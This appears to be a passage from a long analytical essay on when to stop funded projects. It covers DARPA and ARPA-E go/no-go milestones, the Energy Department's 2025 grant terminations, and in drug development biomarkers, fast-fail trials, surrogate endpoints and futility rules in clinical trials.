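In 1971 DARPA began a five-year speech-understanding program in which several groups built competing systems. The program had an unusually clear target, a computer that could handle connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. In 1976 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that their system, Harpy, had met the target, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5%. DARPA still declined to fund the follow-on program that the researchers wanted.

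Accounts differ on the reason. Harpy accepted only sentences in a restricted artificial grammar, and it ran much slower than speech on the computers of the day. The target allowed the restricted grammar, so the researchers could fairly say they had met it, but an official could fairly object that a military user would not talk that way. Heilmeier was by then running the agency, which had taken a stricter view of military usefulness since the Vietnam War.

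The program had run its planned course, so the refusal was not strictly a kill decision. It shows a limit of the eighth question. Passing the final exam shows that a team did what it promised, but the agency still has to ask again who cares, and it can decide against further funding if the exam left out something the user needs. It is harder to say whether DARPA was right. It went back to funding speech recognition in the 1980s, which suggests the subject had more value than the refusal implied, though computers were much faster by then.

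### Phases and competing teams

DARPA commonly divides a program into phases and sets measurable targets for each. Several teams start on the same problem, often with different methods. At the end of a phase, the agency may drop some teams and give the others more money.

Suppose an agency pays six teams $2 million each for the first phase, three of them $6 million each for the second, and one $15 million for the third. The program costs $45 million. Funding all six teams to the end would cost $138 million, and funding only two from start to finish would cost $46 million. The phased program is better than funding two teams throughout if early results predict later ones, because the agency can choose from six teams. Otherwise it is worse, because the agency funds one team, picked at random, to the end instead of two.

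A phase target is absolute, so every team could meet it or miss it, but a reduction from six teams to three is a ranking that cuts the fourth-best team even if it met the target. Cutting that team may be a false kill that nobody will notice. Running teams side by side does help the program manager interpret a missed milestone. With a single team, the manager can't easily tell whether the team was bad or the target was too hard. If five other teams met the target, the team that missed it was probably at fault.

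A DARPA program manager has wide discretion. The manager's office director and the director of DARPA must approve new programs. After that, the program "is his, and he makes it happen", as the defense analyst Richard Van Atta said in testimony quoted by Azoulay and colleagues. At ARPA-E, only the agency's director can formally make funding decisions, but program directors recommend which projects to fund, redirect or end.

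DARPA's directors have differed in how strictly they used milestones. In the 1960s and 1990s, the agency wrote broad calls for proposals and funded people it thought were good. Go/no-go reviews were prominent under Heilmeier and again under Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, who made more use of dated milestones that a team had to meet for its project to continue. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by half, while the total stayed constant. Milestones may have put some academics off, but Tether also moved the agency toward work closer to military use, which would have had the same effect.

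Azoulay and colleagues don't examine whether the strict periods produced better technology than the loose ones, and they note that researchers have had very little access to DARPA's internal records. ARPA-E has been more open, so most of the measurable evidence on go/no-go milestones in agencies of this kind comes from there.

### ARPA-E's quarterly ratings

ARPA-E awards averaged $2.3 million from the agency's first awards to the end of 2015, the period that the National Academies studied. The team and the program director negotiate milestones before work starts. The team reports every quarter, and the program director rates the project green, yellow or red. Green means that the project is on track, yellow that the team has missed milestones but can recover, and red that it has missed important go/no-go milestones and may not recover.

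Program directors rated 55% of project-quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The ratings tend to persist from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The National Academies conclude from this that ratings are more likely to improve than to worsen, citing yellow projects, which turn green much more often than they turn red. But most ratings are green, and 22% of green projects get a worse rating the next quarter. Applying the table to 100 projects with the average mix of colors gives about 15 declines and 10 improvements, as one would expect if most projects start green and run into trouble later.

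A project rated red has about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter. That figure is probably a little high, because the table leaves out projects that ARPA-E ends before their next rating.

Over their lives, 88% of projects had at least one green quarter and 9% were green throughout. Their own program directors rated 39% of projects red in at least one quarter, judging that they had missed an important go/no-go milestone.

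### How many projects ARPA-E ended

ARPA-E ended 25 projects early. The National Academies report this as 25 of 440 completed projects, or about 6%, but elsewhere they count only 234 projects completed by the end of 2015. The 440 probably include projects that were still running. If all 25 are among the 234, the rate is about 11%.

Twenty-two of the 25 projects were rated red when ARPA-E ended them. Somewhere between 90 and 170 projects turned red at some point, so ARPA-E ended between one in eight and one in four of the projects that had missed a go/no-go milestone. The rest continued, and some were red for several quarters in a row before they recovered.

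ARPA-E has no fixed rule for when to stop a project. Judging by the table, a rule to end every project after two red quarters in a row would have stopped up to about a quarter of all projects, compared with the 6% to 11% that ARPA-E stopped. The National Academies defend this discretion with the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months. A rigid rule would end that project for a reason unrelated to the technology.

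The link between red ratings and termination is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the same official gives the rating and recommends the termination. An official who has already decided to end a project is unlikely to rate it green. The link would be stronger evidence if someone else assigned the ratings.

### Milestones that move

ARPA-E's milestones can change during a project, unlike the battery criterion. When a team misses one, the program director tries to find out why, and may lower the target, postpone it or drop it. When a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. In 17% of projects this happened in at least a quarter of the periods measured, or about once a year. The true share of projects with changed milestones is higher, because the agency's database often doesn't record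 a change to the target or date of an existing milestone.

This is close to what McGrath and her colleagues recommended because, they argued, people write rigid criteria when they know least. It also makes the ratings hard to interpret. A project can go from red to yellow because the team solved its problem or because the program director replaced the milestone it had missed. The consultants who analyzed the data found that milestone changes and ratings were correlated, but they could not tell which caused which without a record of why each milestone changed.

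Azoulay and colleagues show that ARPA-E was more likely to expand a project's budget or schedule than to cut it. The average project gained $0.2 million and half a year, and projects with good ratings were the most likely to get more money. ARPA-E also let most troubled projects finish, so its approach was milder than the phrase "go/no-go" suggests.

Program directors leave so often that 70% of projects had at least one change of director. The National Academies found no relationship between a change of director and early termination, after allowing for the type of organization and the initial size and length of the award. The literature on failing projects often advises putting new people in charge, who should be readier to stop a project if people are reluctant to end what they started. The finding does not support that advice, but with only 25 terminations, the analysis could easily have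 missed a moderate effect.

The power to cut projects may matter most for its effect on which ones ARPA-E funds. About half of its projects would not have been funded if the agency had simply ranked applications by their reviewers' scores. Among applications with the same average score, program directors were more likely to choose those that reviewers disagreed about. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the agency can take such risks because it can cut projects that perform poorly, which is the logic of the option to abandon. The National Academies have found no sign that the low-scoring choices did worse, but too few projects had been completed for a proper test.

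### Why lower output does not vindicate the cuts

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, used internal ARPA-E data to study program staff's decisions to end, shrink or expand projects. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that staff shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut.

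This is consistent with staff having picked out the weaker projects. Comparing projects of the same final size also makes sense, because shortened projects would otherwise look worse merely for having had less money. But a shortened project could still produce less than an equally good project of the same length, even if ARPA-E chose which one to shorten at random. A team that had planned for 18 months might spend the last few writing papers and filing patents, while a team that had planned for three years and was stopped at 18 months might have spent all that time building equipment it never got to use.

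ARPA-E could learn whether its cuts were right only by letting a few of the projects it meant to cut, preferably chosen at random, run to the end. Drug companies face the same problem with false kills. Even then, short-term outputs such as papers and patents would be a doubtful measure, since ARPA-E exists to change how people produce and use energy.

Evidence on later results is mixed and concerns ARPA-E as a whole. Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 startups from ARPA-E's first group of awards with 1,262 other clean-technology startups (reported in *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, Physics Today, 2020). After their awards, the ARPA-E startups patented at twice the rate of the others. They did no better at raising venture capital, surviving, going public or finding a buyer, except when compared with startups that ARPA-E had turned down.

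David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, objected that the study left out companies that grew from university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape, as well as $230 million of venture capital. Goldstein replied that she had included only companies that already existed when they got the award, to keep the comparison fair. Both points seem reasonable. If a few very large successes account for most of an agency's value, 25 startups are too few to judge it by. The comparison also cannot show whether ARPA-E cut the right projects, because it does not separate the effect of active management from the effects of funding and selection.

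### The need for measurable goals

Azoulay and colleagues think agencies like DARPA and ARPA-E suit only some kinds of research. One condition is that the mission has quantifiable goals, along with intermediate goals that someone can track. Energy storage meets this condition because everyone can agree on what dollars per kilowatt-hour means.

Azoulay and colleagues' counterexample is the BRAIN Initiative, a US National Institutes of Health program whose stated aim is to revolutionize understanding of the human brain. They doubt that it suits the ARPA model because, although its mission is definite, there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. They also doubt that the model suits the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds basic research where intermediate goals are often hard to define.

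ARPA-E's ratings show why the condition is needed. A program director who can move milestones, extend deadlines and forgive red quarters needs a number to check their own judgment against, because without one a red rating is only an opinion.

Measurable progress is not enough, however. The managers of a brain research program could set a target for the number of neurons that scientists can record at once. Teams could meet it every year without getting closer to understanding the brain, because the target measures only what the recording tools can do. Here again, a measure can be reliable without having predictive validity, and Azoulay and colleagues' condition covers only whether progress can be tracked.

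The ARPA agencies share some of this difficulty because their successes are rare and take many years to show. Azoulay and colleagues write that one success can justify many failures, and that nobody can measure how often one-in-a-thousand ideas occur quickly enough to be useful to politicians. So a program director can check a battery's cost within three years but not whether the battery will transform the grid. Azoulay and colleagues also consider whether giving researchers less control over their own work might hinder exploration, and reply that in the ARPA model exploration happens mainly when program directors design programs and choose projects. All four authors worked on the National Academies' assessment as committee members or consultants, so the two publications are not independent judgments of the model.

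### The Energy Department's terminations of October 2025

Poor performance is a convenient excuse for stopping a project for some other reason. The Department of Energy's mass terminations in October 2025 offer a rare chance to compare the stated reason with evidence from court.

On October 2, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion* (2025) announced the end of 321 awards, some of them from ARPA-E. The announcement, which did not mention milestones, said a "thorough, individualized financial review" had found that the projects did not do enough for the nation's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not give taxpayers a positive return.

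Several recipients sued. In *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright* (2026), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia put the true number of awards at 315, because the department had ended six others months earlier. One recipient was in Canada, and all the rest were in states that had voted against President Trump in 2024. The government's lawyers admitted that "a primary reason" for choosing these awards was whether the recipient was in a "Blue State", one that tends to elect Democrats, and that the plaintiffs' awards were comparable to others elsewhere that the department had not ended.

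In a program on methane emissions in Appalachia, the department canceled awards to recipients in California and Illinois but kept substantively identical ones in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. If the reason had been poor value, it should have canceled all of them or none. On January 12, 2026, Mehta ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The ruling covered only seven grants, worth $27.6 million, and he stressed that political considerations do not always make an agency's decision unlawful. In April he refused to permanently bar future terminations but left the seven earlier ones void, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*.

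The government went further in July, when it acknowledged in court documents that it had ended $7.6 billion in grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright has repeatedly denied that politics played a part. McDonald (2026), in *Wright's Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States*, describes the admission more narrowly: state politics was the only reason the department canceled these awards and not others. On that reading, officials may have disliked a longer list of projects on their merits, but merit did not decide which ones they canceled. In June, another ruling had overturned the cancellation of $82.1 million in grants for 11 projects in five of these states, according to DiGangi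 (2026), in *Judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*.

The claim about missed milestones concerned a different, smaller group of five battery and manufacturing awards, worth about $718 million, that the department canceled in the second week of October. A spokesperson said the projects "had missed milestones" and were not economically viable, but did not specify which milestones (Marshall, 2025, *DOE cancels more than $700M in battery, manufacturing projects*). These cancellations affected planned factories in Republican states such as Kentucky and Missouri, so the admissions about the first group don't show that the reason given for this one was false.

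One of the five recipients, American Battery Technology Company, appealed and won. According to Utility Dive, the department restored the company's $57 million grant for a lithium refinery in Nevada after a series of technical and commercial reviews. It kept the project's technical and commercial milestones and adjusted only the schedule, to allow for the time the review had taken (Bulbulia, 2026). The company may have missed a milestone and persuaded the department that it could recover, as many red projects at ARPA-E did. If so, the missed milestone was not a good enough reason to end the project. Outsiders cannot check the claim for the other four awards without knowing what each company had promised, by when, and what it had delivered.

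The department's inspector general announced an audit of whether the cancellations followed established criteria, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s $7.6 Billion Energy Project Cuts Draw Federal Probe* (2025). The auditors could look for the features of the battery criterion that the spokesperson's statement lacked. They could also check whether projects that had missed similar milestones kept their money, the same comparison that exposed the first group of terminations.

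The savings are doubtful as well. The EFI Foundation's *Unpacking DOE's October Award Cancellations* (2025) reports that 165 of the 321 awards in the first announcement were due to end in 2025 anyway. In the second group, the battery materials company Ascend Elements had already received $206 million of its $316 million award, so stopping it could save at most $110 million. GAO found, according to Utility Dive, that by November the department's office for demonstration projects had not yet released any of the funds committed to its 35 projects marked for termination, so that money had not gone to better projects.

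## Early biological signals and surrogate endpoints

The battery milestone assumed that a cell's early loss of capacity predicts its later loss. Drug companies make similar assumptions when they judge a drug by its effects inside the body, years before anyone knows whether it helps patients.

### From dose to benefit

A biomarker is a measured characteristic, such as a hormone level or the size of a tumor on a scan, that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. FDA's *The BEST Resource* (2016) adds that a biomarker does not assess "how a patient feels, functions, or survives".

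Proof of mechanism is evidence in humans that a drug changes the biological process it targets. Proof of concept is evidence, usually from a phase II trial, that the drug improves the disease. Each is evidence for a step between the dose and the patient's benefit.

| Link | How researchers test it | What a failure counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reaches the target tissue | Drug levels in blood or spinal fluid | This molecule, or this dose |
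| It binds to the target | A scan with a radioactive tracer | This molecule, or this dose |
| It changes what the target does (proof of mechanism) | Brain imaging, electrical recordings, blood tests | The belief that acting on the target has this effect |
| The disease improves in a modest number of patients (proof of concept) | Symptoms or disease measures in phase II | The theory that this process drives the disease |
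| Patients live longer or feel better | Large phase III trials | The drug as a treatment |

A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measure used in place of the final outcome, as blood pressure can be used in place of strokes. Few biomarkers qualify. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) requires a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. The same group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) requires much less of a pharmacodynamic biomarker, which only has to show that a drug is biologically active. A company can reasonably use such a marker to choose a dose but may still have no grounds for using it to predict benefit.

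### Pfizer's three questions

In 2012, Morgan and colleagues at Pfizer published a review of 44 of the company's drug programs that had reached a decision in phase II. They looked for evidence that each drug had reached its target at a sufficient level, bound to it, and had the expected effect on the target's function. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021) gives the results for two of the three groups and the total, so the third group's results can be calculated by subtraction.

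| Evidence on the three questions | Programs | Reached phase III |
|---|---|---|
| All three answered | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| No evidence, or only partial evidence | 12 | 0 |
| The remaining programs | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Total | 44 | 10 (23%) |

If the evidence made no difference, eight or more of the ten successes would fall in the first group by chance less than one time in a thousand. But the groups might differ for other reasons. Scientists can most easily measure a drug's effect on a target they understand well, and drugs for such targets may do better anyway. Pfizer's managers also decided which programs reached phase III, and they probably had more confidence in a drug with good biological evidence. The review therefore shows that the three answers correlated with passing the next gate, but not that they predicted an approved drug.

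*Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020) cites a study of 1,079 cancer drugs in which those developed with biomarkers succeeded 24% of the time and the others 6%. The same doubt applies to this comparison, because companies did not choose at random which drugs would have a biomarker.

Another of Pfizer's findings, which depends less on what caused the successes, is that in 43% of cases Morgan and colleagues could not tell whether the phase II trial had adequately tested the drug's mechanism. After paying for a trial in patients, the company still did not know whether the theory was wrong or the drug had not adequately tested it. Kelly and West write that nearly all the terminated programs had failed to test the mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with the 43%. Even the lower figure means that many of these trials gave the company little help in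 deciding whether to try the same target again with a better molecule.

X32, the Lilly antipsychotic, failed at the first question, so Lilly could have stopped after the brain scan without knowing anything more about schizophrenia.

### Failing a mechanism test and passing one

A failed mechanism test usually justifies a stronger conclusion than a passed one. A drug that can work only by acting on its target will not work if it never reaches that target, but it may reach the target and still fail because the theory of the disease is wrong.

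Suppose 60 of 100 candidates act on their targets as intended. Ten of those 60 would help patients, and none of the other 40 would. A perfect mechanism test would pass the 60 and fail the 40. Stopping the 40 is clearly right, since none of them would help patients. Passing the test raises a candidate's chance of helping patients from 10% to 17%, so it probably still won't help them.

A failed result loses its advantage if the test often misses real effects. If the test detects only half of the drugs that act on their targets, 70 of the 100 candidates fail, and five of those 70 are good. A candidate that fails then has a 7% chance of success, not much below the original 10%, and a company that stopped all 70 would abandon half its good drugs. The 30 that pass still have a 17% chance.

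Failure is also less conclusive when a higher dose is safe, or when the drug may help through a mechanism its developers had not considered. In each case, the people deciding need to know which step failed. If the drug never reached the brain, they can drop the molecule and keep the target. If the drug bound fully to the target and nothing changed, a new molecule for the same target is unlikely to work, provided the measure was sensitive enough to detect a change.

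### The fast-fail trial

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) based its Fast-Fail Trials program on this reasoning. The program was a response to early psychiatric trials whose misleading results had led companies into expensive phase III failures. A drug had to show the predicted effect on the brain before researchers ran a larger trial of its effect on symptoms.

Krystal (2020) reports the first full use of the approach. The drug, later named aticaprant, blocks the kappa-opioid receptor, which dampens the brain's reward system in animals. The researchers hoped that blocking it would relieve anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure common in depression. An earlier scanning study had shown that the drug binds strongly to the receptor at tolerable doses. That gave good answers to the first two of Pfizer's questions, and the trial addressed the third.

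The researchers randomly assigned 89 people with anhedonia and a mood or anxiety disorder to eight weeks of aticaprant or placebo. Before and after treatment, each participant played a game in a scanner in which a symbol showed whether a quick button press could win money, avoid a loss, or do neither. The main measure was activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, while participants waited for a chance to win.

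Aticaprant passed. Average activity after treatment was 0.72 with the drug and 0.33 with placebo, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.13 to 0.99. Both groups had started at about 0.63, so most of the gap came from a fall in the placebo group. Krystal suggests that people respond less to the game when they repeat it, and that the drug raised activity despite this. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the comparison is still fair, but the results fit the idea that the drug kept the response from fading at least as well as the idea that it increased the response.

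Two other results should have tempered expectations. The drug's largest effect was on brain activity while participants waited for a possible loss, which is odd for a measure chosen to represent pleasure. Krystal's team later proposed that the region responds to anything that matters to a person, good or bad. The correlation between changes in brain activity and changes in self-rated anhedonia was also only 0.2. Noisy measurements would lower that figure, and a correlation among patients in one trial is different from predictive validity across many drugs. Still, the case for the biomarker rested on that connection, which was weak in this trial.

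Anhedonia ratings improved somewhat more with the drug than with placebo, while general depression and anxiety scores hardly differed. Under the program's rules, a clear effect on the brain was enough to proceed, whatever the symptom results. Symptom improvement alone would not have been enough, because in a trial this small it could easily be due to chance.

Joshua Gordon, then NIMH's director, said that negative results in such trials "allow researchers to eliminate that target from further consideration" (NIMH's *Fast-Fail Trial Shows New Approach to Identifying Brain Targets for Clinical Treatments*). Krystal is more careful, noting that a drug could fail because the measure is not sensitive enough, and that few suitable measures have well-understood statistical properties. He also concedes that the fast-fail approach had not yet been shown to work, since this was the first attempt.

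### What happened to aticaprant

Johnson & Johnson began its phase II trial of aticaprant in July 2018, before the brain-imaging results were published in the fast-fail paper in March 2020. The trial ended in May 2020. *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist* (Schmidt, Kezic and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which patients whose antidepressant was not working well enough added aticaprant or placebo for six weeks. In the main analysis of 121 patients, depression scores improved by 2.1 points more with the drug than with placebo, on a scale from 0 to 60.

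As is common in phase II, the company had chosen a lenient threshold that a useless drug would meet one time in five. The result would also have narrowly met a one-sided threshold of 5%. But the patients' own ratings of anhedonia, which had improved in the fast-fail trial, barely differed between the groups. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the shorter treatment, the severity of the patients' illness or their other antidepressants could explain this.

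Depression had improved more among patients who began with severe anhedonia, so the company's phase III trials focused on people with depression and moderate to severe anhedonia. Recruitment for two of these trials, which used the same daily dose of 10 mg, began in June 2022.

Neither trial succeeded. In the first, depression scores fell by 12.3 points with aticaprant and 11.4 with placebo (EU Clinical Trials Register, *Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Parallel-group, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy, Safety*, 2025). In the second, which has its own entry in the register, they fell by 10.0 and 9.4. Anhedonia improved by 1.5 points more with the drug than with placebo in the first trial and 0.6 more in the second, on a 68-point scale. All of these differences could easily have arisen by chance.

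On March 6, 2025, Johnson & Johnson (2025) ended its phase III program for aticaprant because of "insufficient efficacy in the target patient population". It reported no new safety problems and said it would look for other uses for the drug. The decision to stop came late. Both trials had run to their planned end, and the program consisted of five studies, according to pharmaphorum's *One of J&J's blockbuster depression hopes has flamed out*. The company had earlier listed aticaprant among products that could each earn $1 billion to $5 billion a year at their peak.

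Going ahead with phase III was not obviously a mistake. Burt and colleagues assumed in their simulation that phase III costs $163 million and a success is worth $2.5 billion. On those figures, a 7% chance of success is enough to justify phase III. A drug with a demonstrated effect on the brain and a positive phase II trial probably had at least that chance.

The fast-fail test may have made aticaprant's failure in phase III easier to interpret, although it did not spare Johnson & Johnson the phase III program. If nobody had known whether the drug acted on the brain, its supporters could have blamed the dose. Because the test had shown that it did, the failure suggested that the problem was the theory that blocking this receptor relieves depression. The two trials alone don't quite settle the question. Combined, they give an average advantage of 0.7 points, but a benefit of about two points,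 much like the one in phase II, is still possible.

Psychiatric Times (2025) reported in January that navacaprant, a second drug that blocks the same receptor, had failed its first phase III trial, with an improvement of 12.5 points on both drug and placebo. HMP Global Learning Network's *Navacaprant Fails Late-Stage MDD Trials* reports that two further trials also failed and that the developer, Neumora, is abandoning the drug. The two drugs have now failed in a total of five phase III trials, so a fault peculiar to aticaprant is an unlikely explanation.

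One false positive, aticaprant, does not show how good the fast-fail test is as a gate. Zhu, who works for the drug company Astellas, argues more generally that even convincing evidence of a drug's activity may not predict its benefit. In Zhu's field, the cognitive problems of schizophrenia, electrical recordings can show that a drug is active, but they do not necessarily correlate with the test scores that decide a phase II trial.

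### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do before a trial can rely on it in place of the final outcome. In plain words, his conditions are:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the final outcome.
- The surrogate and the final outcome are related.
- The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect. Among patients with the same surrogate result, those who took the drug do no better or worse than those who did not.

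People often stop at the third condition. But a measure can predict very accurately which patients will die and still be useless for judging a drug. Gray hair, for example, is associated with a higher risk of death, but dyeing it does not lower that risk. The fourth condition rules out such cases, as well as those in which the drug also affects the outcome by a second route that the surrogate does not reflect.

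Prentice's conditions are hard to use for an early decision because checking them requires a trial that has measured the final outcome. A company can check them on older drugs and then assume that they hold for a new one. That assumption is safest when the new drug works the same way as the older ones. A quick answer would be most welcome for a drug with a new mechanism, but the assumption is least justified there.

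### CAST

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many premature heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths.

The trial was an unusually direct test of a surrogate because its main comparison included only patients whose premature beats a drug had already suppressed in an initial phase. The researchers randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to continue with an active drug, either encainide or flecainide, or to take a placebo.

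After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The drugs had worked as their developers promised at every step except the last. Most likely, they also provoked dangerous rhythms, particularly in hearts that were already damaged. Prentice's fourth condition rules out this kind of second route from drug to outcome, which counting premature beats could not have revealed. Aticaprant's biomarker results led a company to spend money on a drug that did not help, whereas the drugs that looked effective on the surrogate in CAST killed people, and doctors were already prescribing them.

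A kill criterion based on the same surrogate would also have risked stopping a useful drug. Beta-blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, although they suppress premature beats only modestly. A company that dropped every heart drug with a weak effect on premature beats could have dropped beta-blockers and kept encainide.

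## Futility rules and independent monitoring committees in clinical trials

Johnson & Johnson paid for two complete phase III trials before it stopped developing aticaprant. Many sponsors of large trials plan an interim analysis, which compares the treatment groups while the trial is still running. A futility rule specifies how poor the interim results must be before the trial should stop.

Sometimes a trial becomes futile because it can no longer answer its question. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) describes ACTIV-4B, which tested drugs against blood clots in outpatients with COVID-19. Its planners expected 4% to 8% of the control group to die, go to the hospital or have a clot, heart attack or stroke. After 558 patients had started treatment, only five across all four groups had any of these outcomes, too few to show whether any drug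 helped, and the trial stopped. Most futility rules are meant for trials that can still answer their question but in which the drug seems not to work.

### Conditional power

Conditional power is the chance that the final result will be statistically significant, given the results so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues give this formula:

conditional power = Φ( [z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96] / √(1 − t) )

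- *z* is the interim z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. A positive score favors the drug.
- *t* is the fraction of the planned data collected so far.
- *θ* is the average z-score that a full trial would produce if the assumed effect were real.
- 1.96 is the score the drug must beat at the end. A useless drug beats it by luck 2.5% of the time.
- Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve, so that Φ(0) is 50%.

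A trial designed for 90% power has a *θ* of 3.24 if the drug works as well as planned. Suppose that halfway through, *z* is only 0.5. The first half then contributes 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.35, to the final score. If the planned effect is real, the second half should add 1.62, for an expected total of 1.97. This is almost exactly the threshold, so conditional power is 51%. If the current trend continues instead, the second half should add another 0.35, for an expected total of 0.71 and conditional power of 4%.

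A rule to stop below 20% would therefore continue the trial under one assumption and end it under the other, with the same data.

Predictive power accounts for a range of possible treatment effects instead of assuming one. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) describes it as a weighted average of conditional power, with each effect weighted by how plausible it is given the interim data and the planners' prior beliefs.

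| Assumption about the second half | Chance of a significant final result |
|---|---|
| The planned effect is real | 51% |
| Predictive power, with earlier evidence for the planned effect worth one full trial | 31% |
| Predictive power, with no earlier evidence | 11% |
| The current trend continues | 4% |
| The drug has no effect | 1% |

Predictive power is a sensible compromise, but the planners still have to decide how much weight to give their earlier evidence, and here that decision changes the result from 11% to 31%.

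Published reports often omit the assumption about future data used to calculate conditional power. A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for futility found that two-thirds of the reports gave no statistical details. Eleven gave a value for conditional power, but only two of those stated the assumption.

### Good drugs that a futility rule stops

Like any other gate, a futility rule has error rates. The table shows the 20% rule applied once, halfway through the same trial.

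| Assumption used in the rule | Stops if *z* is below | Useless drugs stopped | Effective drugs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned effect | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% |
| Current trend | 0.97 | 83% | 9% |

A futility rule based on the planned effect stops the trial only if patients on the drug are doing worse than those on placebo. It rarely stops trials of effective drugs, but it lets most trials of ineffective ones continue. About half of the effective drugs stopped by a rule based on the current trend would have failed at the end of the trial anyway through bad luck, so that rule raises the overall share of effective drugs missed from 10% to about 15%.

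The better rule depends on the cost of the trial and the return on a successful drug. With Burt and colleagues' phase III figures for both, and assuming that stopping halfway saves half the cost, the current-trend rule saves about $39 million more than the planned-effect rule on each useless drug but loses about $110 million more on each effective one. It is worth using only if useless drugs outnumber effective ones by nearly three to one, which is unlikely in phase III, where more than half of drugs succeed.

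*A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found a similar trade-off. After only 20% to 30% of a trial, the current-trend calculation could show that a treatment had no effect, but it fluctuated widely when the treatment worked as planned, especially at the start.

Each additional interim analysis increases the risk that chance fluctuations will end the trial. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that, with six equally spaced analyses including the final one, the current-trend rule misses 31% of effective drugs. A rule based on the planned effect misses at most 12.5%, even with continuous monitoring.

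They also describe a rule that needs no assumption about the drug's effect. It uses the probability that a barely successful trial would have had interim results as bad as those observed. If trials stop only when this probability is 2.5% or less, those with six analyses miss 11.2% of effective drugs. This rule lets more useless drugs continue than the current-trend rule does.

The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 shows how the current-trend rule can go wrong. It compared the drug nintedanib with placebo, both added to chemotherapy, and measured how long patients lived before their cancer grew. The plan was to consider stopping if conditional power under the current trend fell below 20%. In March 2011, almost halfway through, it was 10%, and the monitoring board recommended stopping enrollment. When researchers analyzed the enrolled patients in July 2012, the drug had reduced the rate of progression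 or death by 17%, a statistically significant result. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power at the interim look would have been 62% if the calculation had assumed the effect the trial was designed to detect.

A bad assumption only partly explains this case. The interim analysis used the treating doctors' judgments of whether a cancer had grown, while the final one used a central review. The final result was only just significant, and the benefit was smaller than planned. A later reanalysis found that conditional power fell below 20% only at the time of the actual interim analysis, so the timing was also unlucky.

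### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule stops some trials of useless drugs that would have passed the final test by luck, so it lowers the false positive rate. Used once at the halfway point, the current-trend rule lowers it from 2.5% to about 2.1%. A sponsor could then set an easier final threshold, which brings the rate back up to 2.5%, but the sponsor must then obey the futility rule. If it continues a trial that should have stopped and still uses the easier threshold, a useless drug has more than a 2.5% chance of passing.

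Statisticians call a futility rule binding when the trial's final threshold depends on the sponsor obeying the rule. With a non-binding rule, the final threshold is unchanged, and the sponsor can continue after a poor interim result without raising the false positive rate above 2.5%. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024) warns that people use "non-binding" both for this statistical property and for the freedom to ignore the rule. They should keep the two meanings separate, because a sponsor may feel free to ignore a rule that is statistically binding.

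FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, generally recommends non-binding futility rules, since the decision to stop may depend on safety and other results besides the main outcome. It can also be worth finishing a trial that will probably show no benefit if doctors already prescribe the treatment, as they did the drugs in CAST, because they may not stop prescribing it without a convincing result.

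This freedom could bring back the problem that fixed criteria are meant to solve. Clinical trials deal with it mainly by controlling who sees the data.

### The monitoring committee

An independent data monitoring committee reviews the interim results and advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace guidance from 2006, strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious harm. FDA's regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent.

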